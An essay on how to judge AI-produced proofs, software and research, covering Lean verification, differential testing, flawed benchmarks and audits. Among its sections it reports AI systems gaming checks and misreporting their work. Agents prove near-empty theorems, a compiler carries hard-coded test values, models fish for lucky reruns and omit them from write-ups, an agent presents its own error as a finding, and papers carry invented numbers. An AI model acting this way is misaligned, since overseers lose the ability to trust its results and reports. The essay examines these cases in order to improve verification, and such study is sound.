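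DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this reply. They say that a theorem that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" stays valid whether or not the hypothesis is true, and that nobody goes through the literature removing the "if". But if the hypothesis were false, Miller's theorem would guarantee nothing about his test. People also began removing the "if" within days, when they used Alpöge's proof to obtain Robin's inequality.

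DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to present one important result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, with a representative who can explain the argument, defend the definitions and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so acceptance would not be evidence for the result. The presentation would be a good test of whether anyone understands the proof, but a weaker test of whether it is correct. Kempe would probably have done well, even though his 1879 proof of the four color theorem contained an error that went unnoticed for eleven years.

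Near the end of their paper, they concede more than the rest of it suggests by counting Lean checks, public examination and later applications as "different grounds for rational inference". Their remaining disagreement with their opponents is mainly about what a proof is for.

### What a theorem lacks without an explanation

The geometer William Thurston gave the best-known answer in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). He thought the important question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of how they do it. Unlike Tymoczko, he thought people were uneasy about the four-color proof because they wanted to know why the theorem was true, and that their unease had little to do with whether the proof was reliable.

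Thurston had seen mathematicians leave a field where theorems arrived faster than understanding. In the 1970s he proved a series of major results about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field and telling students to avoid it, because they thought he was solving all the good problems. Thurston believed that plenty remained. He partly blamed his own papers, which gave experts the proofs but did not give newcomers his way of thinking. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he worked much harder to explain his ideas, and many people joined in.

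The foliation theorems were correct and their author understood them, but mathematicians still abandoned the field after they appeared. Hundreds of AI-written proofs could have the same effect on many fields at once. Terence Tao, whom DeMillo and Lipton cite, has warned that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating ones.

An example in *The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) shows the difference between proving a result and understanding it. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time proves that the total is 5,050. Another way is to write the list forward, write it backward underneath, and add each column, which gives a hundred copies of 101, or twice the total. Both methods prove the answer, but someone who has seen the second can find the sum of the first thousand numbers, 500,500, almost immediately.

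Researchers already find this kind of insight missing from AI-written proofs. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses a proof by OpenAI that starts from one of his papers and goes beyond it. He thinks checking the calculations might take him an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried this approach or what else the techniques could prove.

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call verified proofs that nobody understands "odorless". They explain that experienced mathematicians often judge an argument by its "smell" before they check the steps. A proof with a clear strategy smells good because readers can see how it handles each main difficulty, and they can probably fix a stray sign error while keeping the same approach. Training an AI system only to satisfy a checker does not reward it for making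 its strategy clear. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with formal proofs that were correct but contained redundant or inexplicable steps.

When the argument in an ordinary paper seems right to an experienced mathematician, that impression is evidence that the theorem is true. Once several proof-checking kernels have accepted a formal proof, such an impression adds very little further evidence of its truth, and it matters mostly to people who want to use the ideas elsewhere.

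A proof can also be valuable without being correct. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that a proof can be valuable even if nobody could turn it into a formal one. By "epistemic value" they mean how well a proof serves the purposes for which mathematicians use proofs, and they deliberately do not focus on whether it justifies the theorem. Kempe's proof that four colors suffice was wrong, but it fits their claim well because Heawood adapted it to show that five colors are always enough, and Appel and Haken built on its strategy. Still, for eleven years people who relied on Kempe's proof had no valid proof of the theorem.

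### The case for settling the truth first

Thomas Hales already understood his proof of the Kepler conjecture when he announced Flyspeck. He wanted reliability. He argued in *Formal Proof* (2008) that proof assistants have far lower error rates than even the most prestigious journals. The feeling of understanding is a poor substitute for verification, because people can feel they understand an argument that doesn't work, as Kempe's readers did.

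Jeremy Avigad, whom Weatherall and Wolfson quote, defends the more general view that "a formal derivation suffices to justify the informal claim", assuming that competent people can agree on the formal version of the claim. He also values the insight that informal proofs provide, so he can accept much of what they say about it. But he thinks an informal proof justifies a claim because it corresponds to a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson think this is backward, because logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted.

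Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, compares proofs with programs. Nobody can explain what a neural network has learned about chess, but people still call it a program, and it can beat them. Similarly, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. His definition does not require anybody to understand the list. The comparison is fair because people can test both without understanding them, by playing against the program or checking the proof with a kernel.

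In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell people whether any mathematical statement is true. He feared it would ruin mathematics, because he thought people invent their most useful methods while looking for proofs and would stop looking if they had the oracle. But a formal proof gives people much more than the oracle would, because it contains a complete argument that they can study and simplify, as Sernau and his colleagues did with Alpöge's.

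Explanations often come after the first proof. The prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out, had been proved about fifty years before Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found an elementary proof. A proof that a machine helped to find can still be explainable. Gamburd (2026) reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that in August 2026 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used AI and Lean in work on singularities in fluids, and that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

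However, a good explanation may take decades or never arrive. The four-color proof still needed hundreds of configurations when Gonthier formalized it. Gamburd adds that developers train AI systems with rewards from a proof checker, so nothing pushes the systems toward proofs that people can follow. He quotes Peter Sarnak, who worries about a future of knowing that important statements are true "but not understanding why".

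Park fears that universities will stop paying people to understand mathematics once machines can find and check proofs. West Virginia University voted in 2023 to end its graduate mathematics programs during a budget deficit, long before AI could do this. Park proposes funded positions for mathematicians who would reconstruct, simplify and explain major machine proofs instead of proving new theorems. He says that people can have every reason to trust a checked proof before anyone has explained it.

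### Is believing Lean an appeal to authority?

Some mathematicians believe what Lean verifies but are uneasy about doing so. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, calls such belief "basically an appeal to authority". He says he will not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

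Friedman takes this standard from Descartes, who tried to accept only what he could not doubt. One of his examples is the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to picture a third point will soon see why there can't be one, so trying to doubt the claim produces understanding. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. Lean checks the proof in place of the skeptic, but a person who reads only the verdict learns nothing from the exchange.

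Friedman is right that someone who believes a theorem only because Lean checked its proof has reasons that are about the checker and not about the theorem. But anyone with a large enough computer can rerun Lean's check, try a different kernel or read the kernel's code, while a famous professor's judgment is much harder to inspect. Friedman's standard would also rule out most of what mathematicians say they know, since few have studied the proof of every theorem they cite. His argument is a good reason to keep studying proofs, but it does not make a checked theorem any less likely to be true.

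### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

Many mathematicians want to protect both certainty and understanding. Alper, Barany and colleagues' *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) names both among the characteristic values of proof. The declaration grew out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden, and a working group of 16 people published it in June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

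The working group asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and other software, and to provide formal proofs where feasible. Human authors should take full responsibility for correctness and citations, and keep the credit. They should also search for the earlier work behind an AI result, and say in the paper if they can't trace it satisfactorily.

The group says mathematical organizations should set standards that address the risks of automated methods. These might include a human description of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, or outside review before submission. The group also says results should still go through peer review, and it calls for research laboratories independent of industry. It asks governments to consult experts instead of relying on press releases, and to regulate the AI industry. It asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet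 the same standards and let their employees speak openly about company policy.

None of this requires people to reject a proof that nobody has explained yet. The organization behind Mathlib and an institute that Avigad directs both endorsed the declaration, so at least some leading supporters of formal proof find its demands reasonable. OpenAI's October release did not meet those demands. As Friedman points out, the papers list only "OpenAI" as their author, so no individual is publicly responsible for a mistake.

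### What five experts added to a machine check

In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a mathematical object. Proving this is half of another Clay prize problem. Physicists use the theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had defined it rigorously in four dimensions. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI arranged a group of outside experts for this result and for each of two others announced with it. Their job was to understand and verify the proofs, explain them to others, check the credit given to earlier work, and decide how to release the material.

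The five members of the Yang–Mills committee included its chair, David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and Arthur Jaffe, who had helped write the official description of the Clay problem. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote on 3 November that they were comparing the Lean definitions and statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with OpenAI's informal version.

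The comparison revealed a problem. In a further statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

A theorem would be too weak in this way if it established only that some quantum field theory satisfies the usual general axioms. Physicists have long known of such theories in which particles never interact, so the theorem would be true without describing the strong force. Only someone who knows what distinguishes Yang–Mills theory from simpler theories could notice this.

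The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. A proof checker cannot detect this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the ideas. The statement of 25 November identified the failure but did not name the work or report a correction.

DeMillo and Lipton reasonably object to companies choosing their own reviewers, but this committee publicly criticized OpenAI's test theorem and its citations. People also complained about the committee's decision to hold back the material during the review. On 25 November the committee released everything it still had, marked as unassessed and with a list of known problems, so people OpenAI did not choose can now examine it too.

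### Which purposes need understanding

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between rebuilding a formal proof and independently reconstructing its argument. Rebuilding is enough for anyone who only needs to know that the theorem is true. A number theorist could use the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another proof, a programmer could rely on Miller's test, and someone searching for a counterexample could stop.

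Teaching a theorem takes more than knowing that it has been proved. A lecturer who knows only that Lean accepted the proof can state the theorem correctly, but cannot tell a student why it needs a particular condition. Extending a result is harder still, because someone who wants to prove the hypothesis for a wider family of functions has to know which parts of Alpöge's argument depend on special features of the Dirichlet L-functions. Lean's check does not show which parts those are. Assigning credit also requires somebody who knows the field well enough to recognize an old idea in a new form.

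To spot a wrong definition, a person has to understand the subject and the statement, but usually not the whole proof. Following the proof can still help. If a theorem that should be hard has a one-paragraph proof, as `TooEasy` did, the statement is probably wrong. In a proof of several million lines, such an easy step could go unnoticed.

People who want an explanation can accept the theorem before they have one. If a kernel had verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician could cite the result today and spend the next ten years working out why it is true. Kempe's readers also studied a proof they thought was correct, but they had no kernel to detect its mistake.

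## Accepting code written by AI

Most people who use a program want it to work and don't mind if nobody can explain why it does. The checks that mathematicians developed have counterparts for programs. A specification takes the place of the formal statement, and a proof assistant can check a proof that the program meets it. Code review, in which another programmer reads the code, is similar to refereeing. Developers can also use differential testing, in which they run two separately written programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

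Code differs from mathematics mainly in that most programs have no exact description of what they should do, whereas mathematicians usually start with a clear claim. Even the programming language Python has a manual but no precise definition, as Andrews and Zhang (2026) explain in *Formalizing CPython*. In practice, the behavior of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, serves as the definition.

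### Four ways to check a sorting routine

Suppose an AI system writes a routine that puts a list of numbers in increasing order. A test gives the routine an input with a known answer, such as 3, 1, 2, which should become 1, 2, 3. Running thousands of tests takes very little effort, but a routine that stored the answers to those tests and returned nonsense for every other list would pass them all. A reviewer would notice the stored answers immediately but might overlook a mistake that affects only lists with repeated numbers.

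Differential testing can find errors without known answers. The developer runs the new routine and an older one on the same randomly generated lists. If the outputs differ, at least one routine is wrong. This method misses errors that the two routines share and errors on lists that the developer didn't generate.

A proof covers every possible list, but it shows only that the routine meets its specification. If the specification demands only sorted output, a routine that always returns an empty list has a valid proof:

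```
def emptySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem inOrder (xs : List Nat) :
    (emptySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The theorem states that no number in the output is larger than a number after it. An empty list satisfies this because it contains no numbers. The test with 3, 1, 2 would have shown that the routine was wrong, so a few ordinary tests are worth running even on a program with a proof.

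To repair the specification, the developer can add that the output must be a rearrangement of the input:

```
def SortsCorrectly (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

`Perm` is short for permutation, and means each number appears equally often in both lists. This rules out `emptySort` and any routine that drops repeated numbers. For any list of numbers, only one output now meets the specification. But the specification doesn't cover speed. A routine could meet it by trying every order until it found the right one, and 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orders.

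A slow program can also serve as the specification, as de Moura (2026) suggests in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* For sorting, the slow program might repeatedly pick out the smallest number left. Developers can test the fast routine against it on a million random lists, or have an AI system prove that the two always agree. In a small example from a March 2026 talk, de Moura wrote three lines that apply a function to every item in a tree, and an AI system wrote 70 lines containing an optimized version and a proof that it gives the same results. Someone who has read the three lines and the statement of the theorem doesn't need to read the rest.

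### Testing C compilers against each other

The best-known demonstration of differential testing is *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011). They built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced that version probably had a bug.

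It was difficult to write random programs that each have only one correct output. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behavior undefined, including what happens when certain sums are too large to store. In 52 other cases, it lets the compiler choose among several options. A program that depends on any of these can give different outputs under two correct compilers, so Csmith has to avoid them all.

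In three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255. The researchers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, so shared errors seem to have been much rarer among compilers than among the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students.

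One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve what a program does. Csmith still found bugs in it. Six were in the first stage of translation, which had no proof. In one of these, CompCert incorrectly compared −1 with a number that is always 0 or 1, apparently because it treated −1 as a huge positive number. Two other bugs came from an incomplete formal description of the PowerPC processor. The description left out the size limit for a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce −44,432 where the lowest possible value is −32,768. The next program in the chain caught the error.

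Csmith found bugs in the middle, optimizing stages of every compiler except CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which it could find no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence that the proofs helped, because the same method had found bugs in all the others. The testing also checked CompCert's formal descriptions of C and the processor, which the proofs could not. Regehr, one of the Csmith researchers, notes that CompCert's correctness depends on these descriptions and that differential testing is an alternative to examining them by hand.

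### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Programs that rely on networks and disks have more parts that a proof may not cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of data on several servers, which follow a protocol (a set of rules) to keep the copies consistent. The developers had written formal proofs that their programs do this correctly.

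Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs. They read the code and specifications, and they built a tool that duplicates messages, interrupts writes to disk and imitates errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven involved the layer that connects the verified code to its surroundings, such as the network and the disk.
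- Three were in the verification tools, and two of these could lead the tools to accept incorrect programs.
- Two were in specifications.

Verdi's developers had assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, so a server crashed if it received only part of one. Verdi also erased its old saved copy of the data before the new copy was safely on the disk, so a crash between the two steps would have lost data. Code generated from a verified function also crashed, because it ran out of memory when one server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The function was logically correct, but the proofs did not cover memory use.

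The researchers found no protocol bugs, even though they looked specifically for them and such bugs are common in mature systems without proofs. Three prototypes are a small sample, but almost all the bugs in CompCert were also at the edges of what its developers had proved.

The bug in IronFleet's specification concerned repeated messages. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and if a server doesn't recognize the repeat, a customer could pay $100 twice. IronFleet had code to prevent this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require protection against repeats. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and that software built on top of IronFleet could handle repeats. That is a reasonable design, but a user who knew only that IronFleet was "verified" might not have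 added the protection.

Anyone can test a specification by deliberately breaking the program, for example by deleting a line that matters, and running the verification again. If it still succeeds, the specification probably leaves something out.

### When AI writes both the program and the proof

Until recently, few developers could afford to prove that their programs were correct. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works for the organization that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a compression library used in countless systems, in Lean. De Moura reports that Claude did this with very little human guidance. The new version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved several theorems about it. The main one, slightly simplified, is:

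```
theorem roundTrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

It states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original data. By June, a limit that the user chooses had replaced the fixed gigabyte, according to Lean (2026).

On its own, this theorem doesn't require the data to become smaller, since a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that other programs can open the compressed files, so the tests are still important evidence about the format. It applies only to the Lean version, while most systems still run the original C library.

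In April, the blogger kirancodes looked for bugs in the new version and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the testing would not know the code had proofs. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs. After almost 106 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the Lean code, but two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

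One bug was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. It used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes crashed the program. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software for every Lean program. If a program requested 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes of space, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own records. The total was too large to store and wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. Every version of Lean 4 had this bug at the time.

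Other projects suggest that zlib was not an isolated success. De Moura reports that ten AI agents built a small programming language in one weekend, with 52 theorems and five optimizations that they proved correct. He says he wrote none of the code. In April he described how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey had used an AI assistant to verify a safety checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs. Sergey produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days. A researcher at the security firm zkSecurity uses AI agents to write programs in a processor's own instructions and prove them correct in Lean.

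### Proofs that a broken program would pass

Andrews and Zhang's work on CPython, published in November 2026, is much larger, and it shows what can go wrong when people ask AI systems for proofs. By then, their agents had written 613,318 lines of Lean and 18,898 theorems and lemmas. For each function in CPython, an agent wrote a Lean copy that followed the original line by line. It ran the copy and real Python on at least 50,000 difficult inputs, and any difference meant the copy was wrong. The agent then stated something that should always be true of the function and tried to prove it. If the statement was false, the agent proved that it was false. A second agent reviewed the work and tried to break it.

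The work led to 418 bug reports about Python. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Trying to prove a statement is a good way to find such bugs because a proof must cover rare cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is searching the dictionary for it.

At first, Andrews and Zhang asked the agents to copy every function and prove at least one thing about each. The agents did so, but fewer than half of the functions examined in a review passed. The proofs were valid, but many of the theorems established almost nothing about the code. For example, some stated that if a function returns a number, that number is at least zero. A function that always crashes satisfies this, because it never returns anything.

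The reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could pass the same proof. A theorem that the function always returns the right count rules out versions that crash, return zero for very large numbers or are off by one. In one file, the agent accepted none of 142 functions in the first round and 135 after five rounds. By November the project had 4,071 accepted functions and covered 16 percent of CPython.

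Even a strong theorem can be wrong about real Python if the Lean copy leaves something out. For example, the copy of Python's JSON encoder, which turns data into text, left out the possibility that the computer runs out of memory. So Andrews and Zhang also test every accepted theorem against real Python. The results still aren't certain, because the reviewer is also an AI agent and may make the same errors as the first agent.

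De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs. His claim holds only if people control the specification, since an agent that chooses what to prove can choose something easy, as the CPython agents did.

### How passing tests can mislead

Tests can also be wrong, and developers often rely on test scores to decide which AI system to trust. SWE-bench Verified was a standard coding benchmark with 500 problems from real Python projects. The AI system reads a description of each problem, changes the code, and succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, partly because many of the tests rejected correct code.

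OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a solution that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that the description did not include. One description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three.

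The 138 problems were unusually hard, so the error rate for the whole benchmark is lower. Still, the 82 flawed problems among them (59.4 percent) make up about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, had put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The best published score was 80.9 percent, so models had little room left to improve without cheating.

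A model could do better if it had seen the answers in training, since the problems come from public projects and companies train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had added the option. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and of the human fix when given only the problem's identification number. Epoch AI guards against models looking up the fix during the test by blocking internet access and deleting the part of each project's history that contains it.

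A program can also pass its tests without doing the whole task. Anthropic used a team of AI agents to build a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks. De Moura says it contains fixed values that exist only to pass its tests. The compiler can also build a working version of Linux, so it does much more than repeat stored answers. Still, its test results probably make it look more reliable than it is. Tests on new random programs, such as those Csmith generates, would be harder to pass this way.

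### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent called Devin, designed the FrontierCode benchmark to avoid these problems. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe the first version in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and one that meets them all can still lose points for style or design.

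The AI system also has to write its own tests, which must fail on the original code, because a test that passes before the repair hasn't detected the bug. To find gaps in the grading, each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution. The author also writes an unusual but correct solution to check that the grading accepts it.

Running a program does not show whether it meets every requirement. One task asked for a single function to handle every warning message. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was the same, but if someone later changed where warnings go, each long warning would be split between two places. A reviewer can notice this by reading the code.

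Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds requirements that a careful programmer would infer without instructions. For example, if the user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place, the AI system should fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent, compared with 54.6 percent on the benchmark's previous version. A solution that meets every essential requirement can still lose points, so at least 45.5 percent of the model's solutions met them all.

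Cognition keeps the tasks secret to prevent leaks, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading. The company found that human-approved code is an imperfect standard. In 80 percent of the tasks, the model answer differs from the change the project originally accepted, and an audit of one accepted change revealed a security flaw.

### What to specify, prove, test and read

A benchmark score is evidence about an AI system's average performance, but each program still needs its own checks. How many it needs depends on how much harm a failure would cause.

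| Type of software | Specify | Prove | Test | Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script for one person, with results that are easy to undo | A few examples with known answers | Nothing | The examples, on a copy of the data | The output |
| An app or website that its developers can repair quickly | What each feature must do and must leave unchanged | Simple properties of important parts, if this is cheap | Cases the AI system has not seen, and random inputs compared with the old version | The tests, and any code that handles passwords, payments or stored data |
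| Software that could injure people, leak secrets or destroy data | Exactly what the critical part must do, and what it assumes about its surroundings | That the critical part meets its specification | Everything outside the proof, with simulated failures | The specification, the assumptions and all critical code outside the proof |

Some companies already rely on specifications and tests alone. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes StrongDM, a security software company where AI agents write, test and release programs. People write the specifications and choose test scenarios, but nobody reads the code. This could work for a small tool, but it is hard to justify for security software unless proofs cover the critical parts, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the scenarios missed.

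Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI-written program to back up its patient records. The specification should require that restoring a backup returns exactly the records that were saved. It should also require that at least one complete backup survives if the computer crashes at any moment, and that only authorized staff can read the records. Someone who knows how the hospital uses its records should read these requirements before the AI system starts writing the program. AI systems can draft specifications, but de Moura argues that confirming "yes, this is what I meant" is still a job for people.

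The AI system can then prove that the program meets the first requirement, much as Claude did for zlib. A proof of the second requirement depends on assumptions about the disk, such as that data is safe once the disk confirms the write, and people need to read those assumptions too. To test the specification, the developers can make two faulty versions of the program, one that leaves out the last patient and one that erases the old backup too early. Verification should fail for both.

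The hospital should also test the finished program by cutting the power during a backup, filling the disk and restoring all the records on a different computer. A programmer should read the code that controls access and communicates with the disk and network, but nobody has to read the proof.

All of this applies only to the version the hospital checked. De Moura, quoted in Mines Paris – PSL's *A New Culture of Mathematical Proof* (2026), points out that code keeps changing and proofs have to change with it. The hospital should rerun the proof checker and the tests after each update. The specification and the tests, like a list of approved axioms, should be kept where the AI system can't edit them.

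## Accepting research done by AI

A proof can show that a hospital's backup program returns exactly the records it saved. Suppose the hospital then asks an AI agent whether text reminders reduce missed appointments. The agent goes through last year's records and reports that patients who got reminders missed 8 percent of their appointments, while other patients missed 12 percent.

A proof assistant could confirm that the percentages follow from the recorded numbers, but not that reminders work, because that claim doesn't follow from axioms. The recorded numbers may not match what happened, since some appointments may be missing and one clinic may have counted late cancellations as missed appointments while another did not. The agent also had to decide which patients to compare and which months to include, and another reasonable choice might have made the difference disappear.

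Researchers check empirical findings by repeating the work and testing predictions, and much human research fails these checks. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite studies in which 36 percent of psychology findings and 61 percent of economics findings held up when other teams repeated the experiments. In another study, researchers could reproduce the computed results of only 26 percent of a sample of papers in the journal *Science*. The findings of an AI-written paper can therefore be much less certain than a Lean proof and still be as reliable as research people already use.

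It makes sense to start with the cheapest check, because a report that fails it may not be worth the cost of the others.

### Tracing each claim to its source

The easiest check is to trace each claim to its source. At the hospital, someone opens the results file, finds the 8 and 12 percent, and confirms that the code calculated them from last year's records. This catches invented numbers and real numbers used in the wrong place, such as a percentage from a trial run on 50 patients. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) includes a checklist for this that covers methods as well as numbers. The checker confirms that every function and setting in the report matches the code, and opens each cited paper to see whether it supports the claim.

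Audits have found many such errors in papers by automated research systems. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarizes one in which five of twelve experiments failed to run properly and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports an audit of 75 papers in which up to 21 percent of a system's references were invented. Some papers described methods that did not match the work or gave scores on the wrong scale. The audit accompanied a new system that its developers present as more reliable, so they had an interest in finding faults in its rivals.

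Most of the wrong numbers in AI-written papers may be misreported rather than invented. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. The researchers took 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers and had people trace them through the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run.

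Searching the files for a number is therefore a poor check, because it would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels on the result it might have come from. Of the 85 claims it certified, people judged 78 to be traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so an uncertified number warrants a closer look rather than rejection.

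The pass rate of 21 in 135 is also less reliable than it looks. When the researchers had a second AI judge grade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many of them as the first judge had.

Tracing requires the code, logs and result files, so a reader who has only the paper is much less able to judge the research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes another audit in which judgments based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7 percent of the time. The test set was balanced, so guessing would have been right about half the time. With the files from the work, accuracy rose to 81.5 percent. AI reviewers that see only the paper are also easy to fool. In one set of tests, they accepted up to 82 percent of fabricated papers.

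*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in papers. All the systems had trouble noticing when a paper left out something a reader needs, as one would expect, since an omission leaves nothing on the page to look wrong. A similar study at the University of Chicago found that the best configuration caught 71.6 percent of planted errors, though real errors may be harder or easier to spot.

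Some automated systems keep the necessary files by design. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that wrote 166 papers about AI and kept the plans, code, logs and results behind them. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers and found some strong work, but also narrow experiments, weak methods and integrity problems.

### Rerunning the analysis and trying another one

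The next check is to run the same code on the same data. If the hospital's code now gives 9 percent instead of 8, someone may have edited the number by hand, or the agent may have used a file it later changed. Rerunning also shows whether the report includes everything needed to produce the result. But it repeats any mistake in the code or the data, so a matching result shows only that the number came from that analysis.

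A rerun can also repeat a lucky result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two AI models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way to train language models. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that the models had not seen. Neither model came close to matching it, and Sol's method achieved about 15 percent of the technique's improvement after adjustments. Both models repeatedly ran nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

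Suppose a useless method scores 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points due to chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 runs will score about 53.7 on average. Anyone who repeats that run with the same random numbers will get the same high score. Running the method 20 more times with new random numbers and averaging all the scores would give about 50.

Reanalysis means using a different method on the same data, and it catches errors caused by the first analyst's method. At the hospital, patients who gave a mobile number may be more organized than those who didn't, and might have missed fewer appointments even without reminders. A second analyst could compare the same patients before and after they signed up. If the difference shrinks from four points to one, most of the original difference came from the kind of person who signs up.

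The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to carry out a small pilot experiment on other AI models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra set the limit on the models' output too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Every number could have been traceable despite this mistake, and a rerun with the same limit would probably have given similar results. A second analyst who counted "no answer" separately from "wrong answer" would have noticed the problem.

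### New data and predictions made in advance

Replication with new data takes more work, because somebody has to collect the data. It catches findings that arose by chance or apply only to one place. The hospital could ask three others for their records and see whether patients who get reminders miss fewer appointments there too. However, replication won't catch a bias that the new data share with the old. If organized people are more likely to sign up for reminders at every hospital, all four will show a difference even if reminders do nothing.

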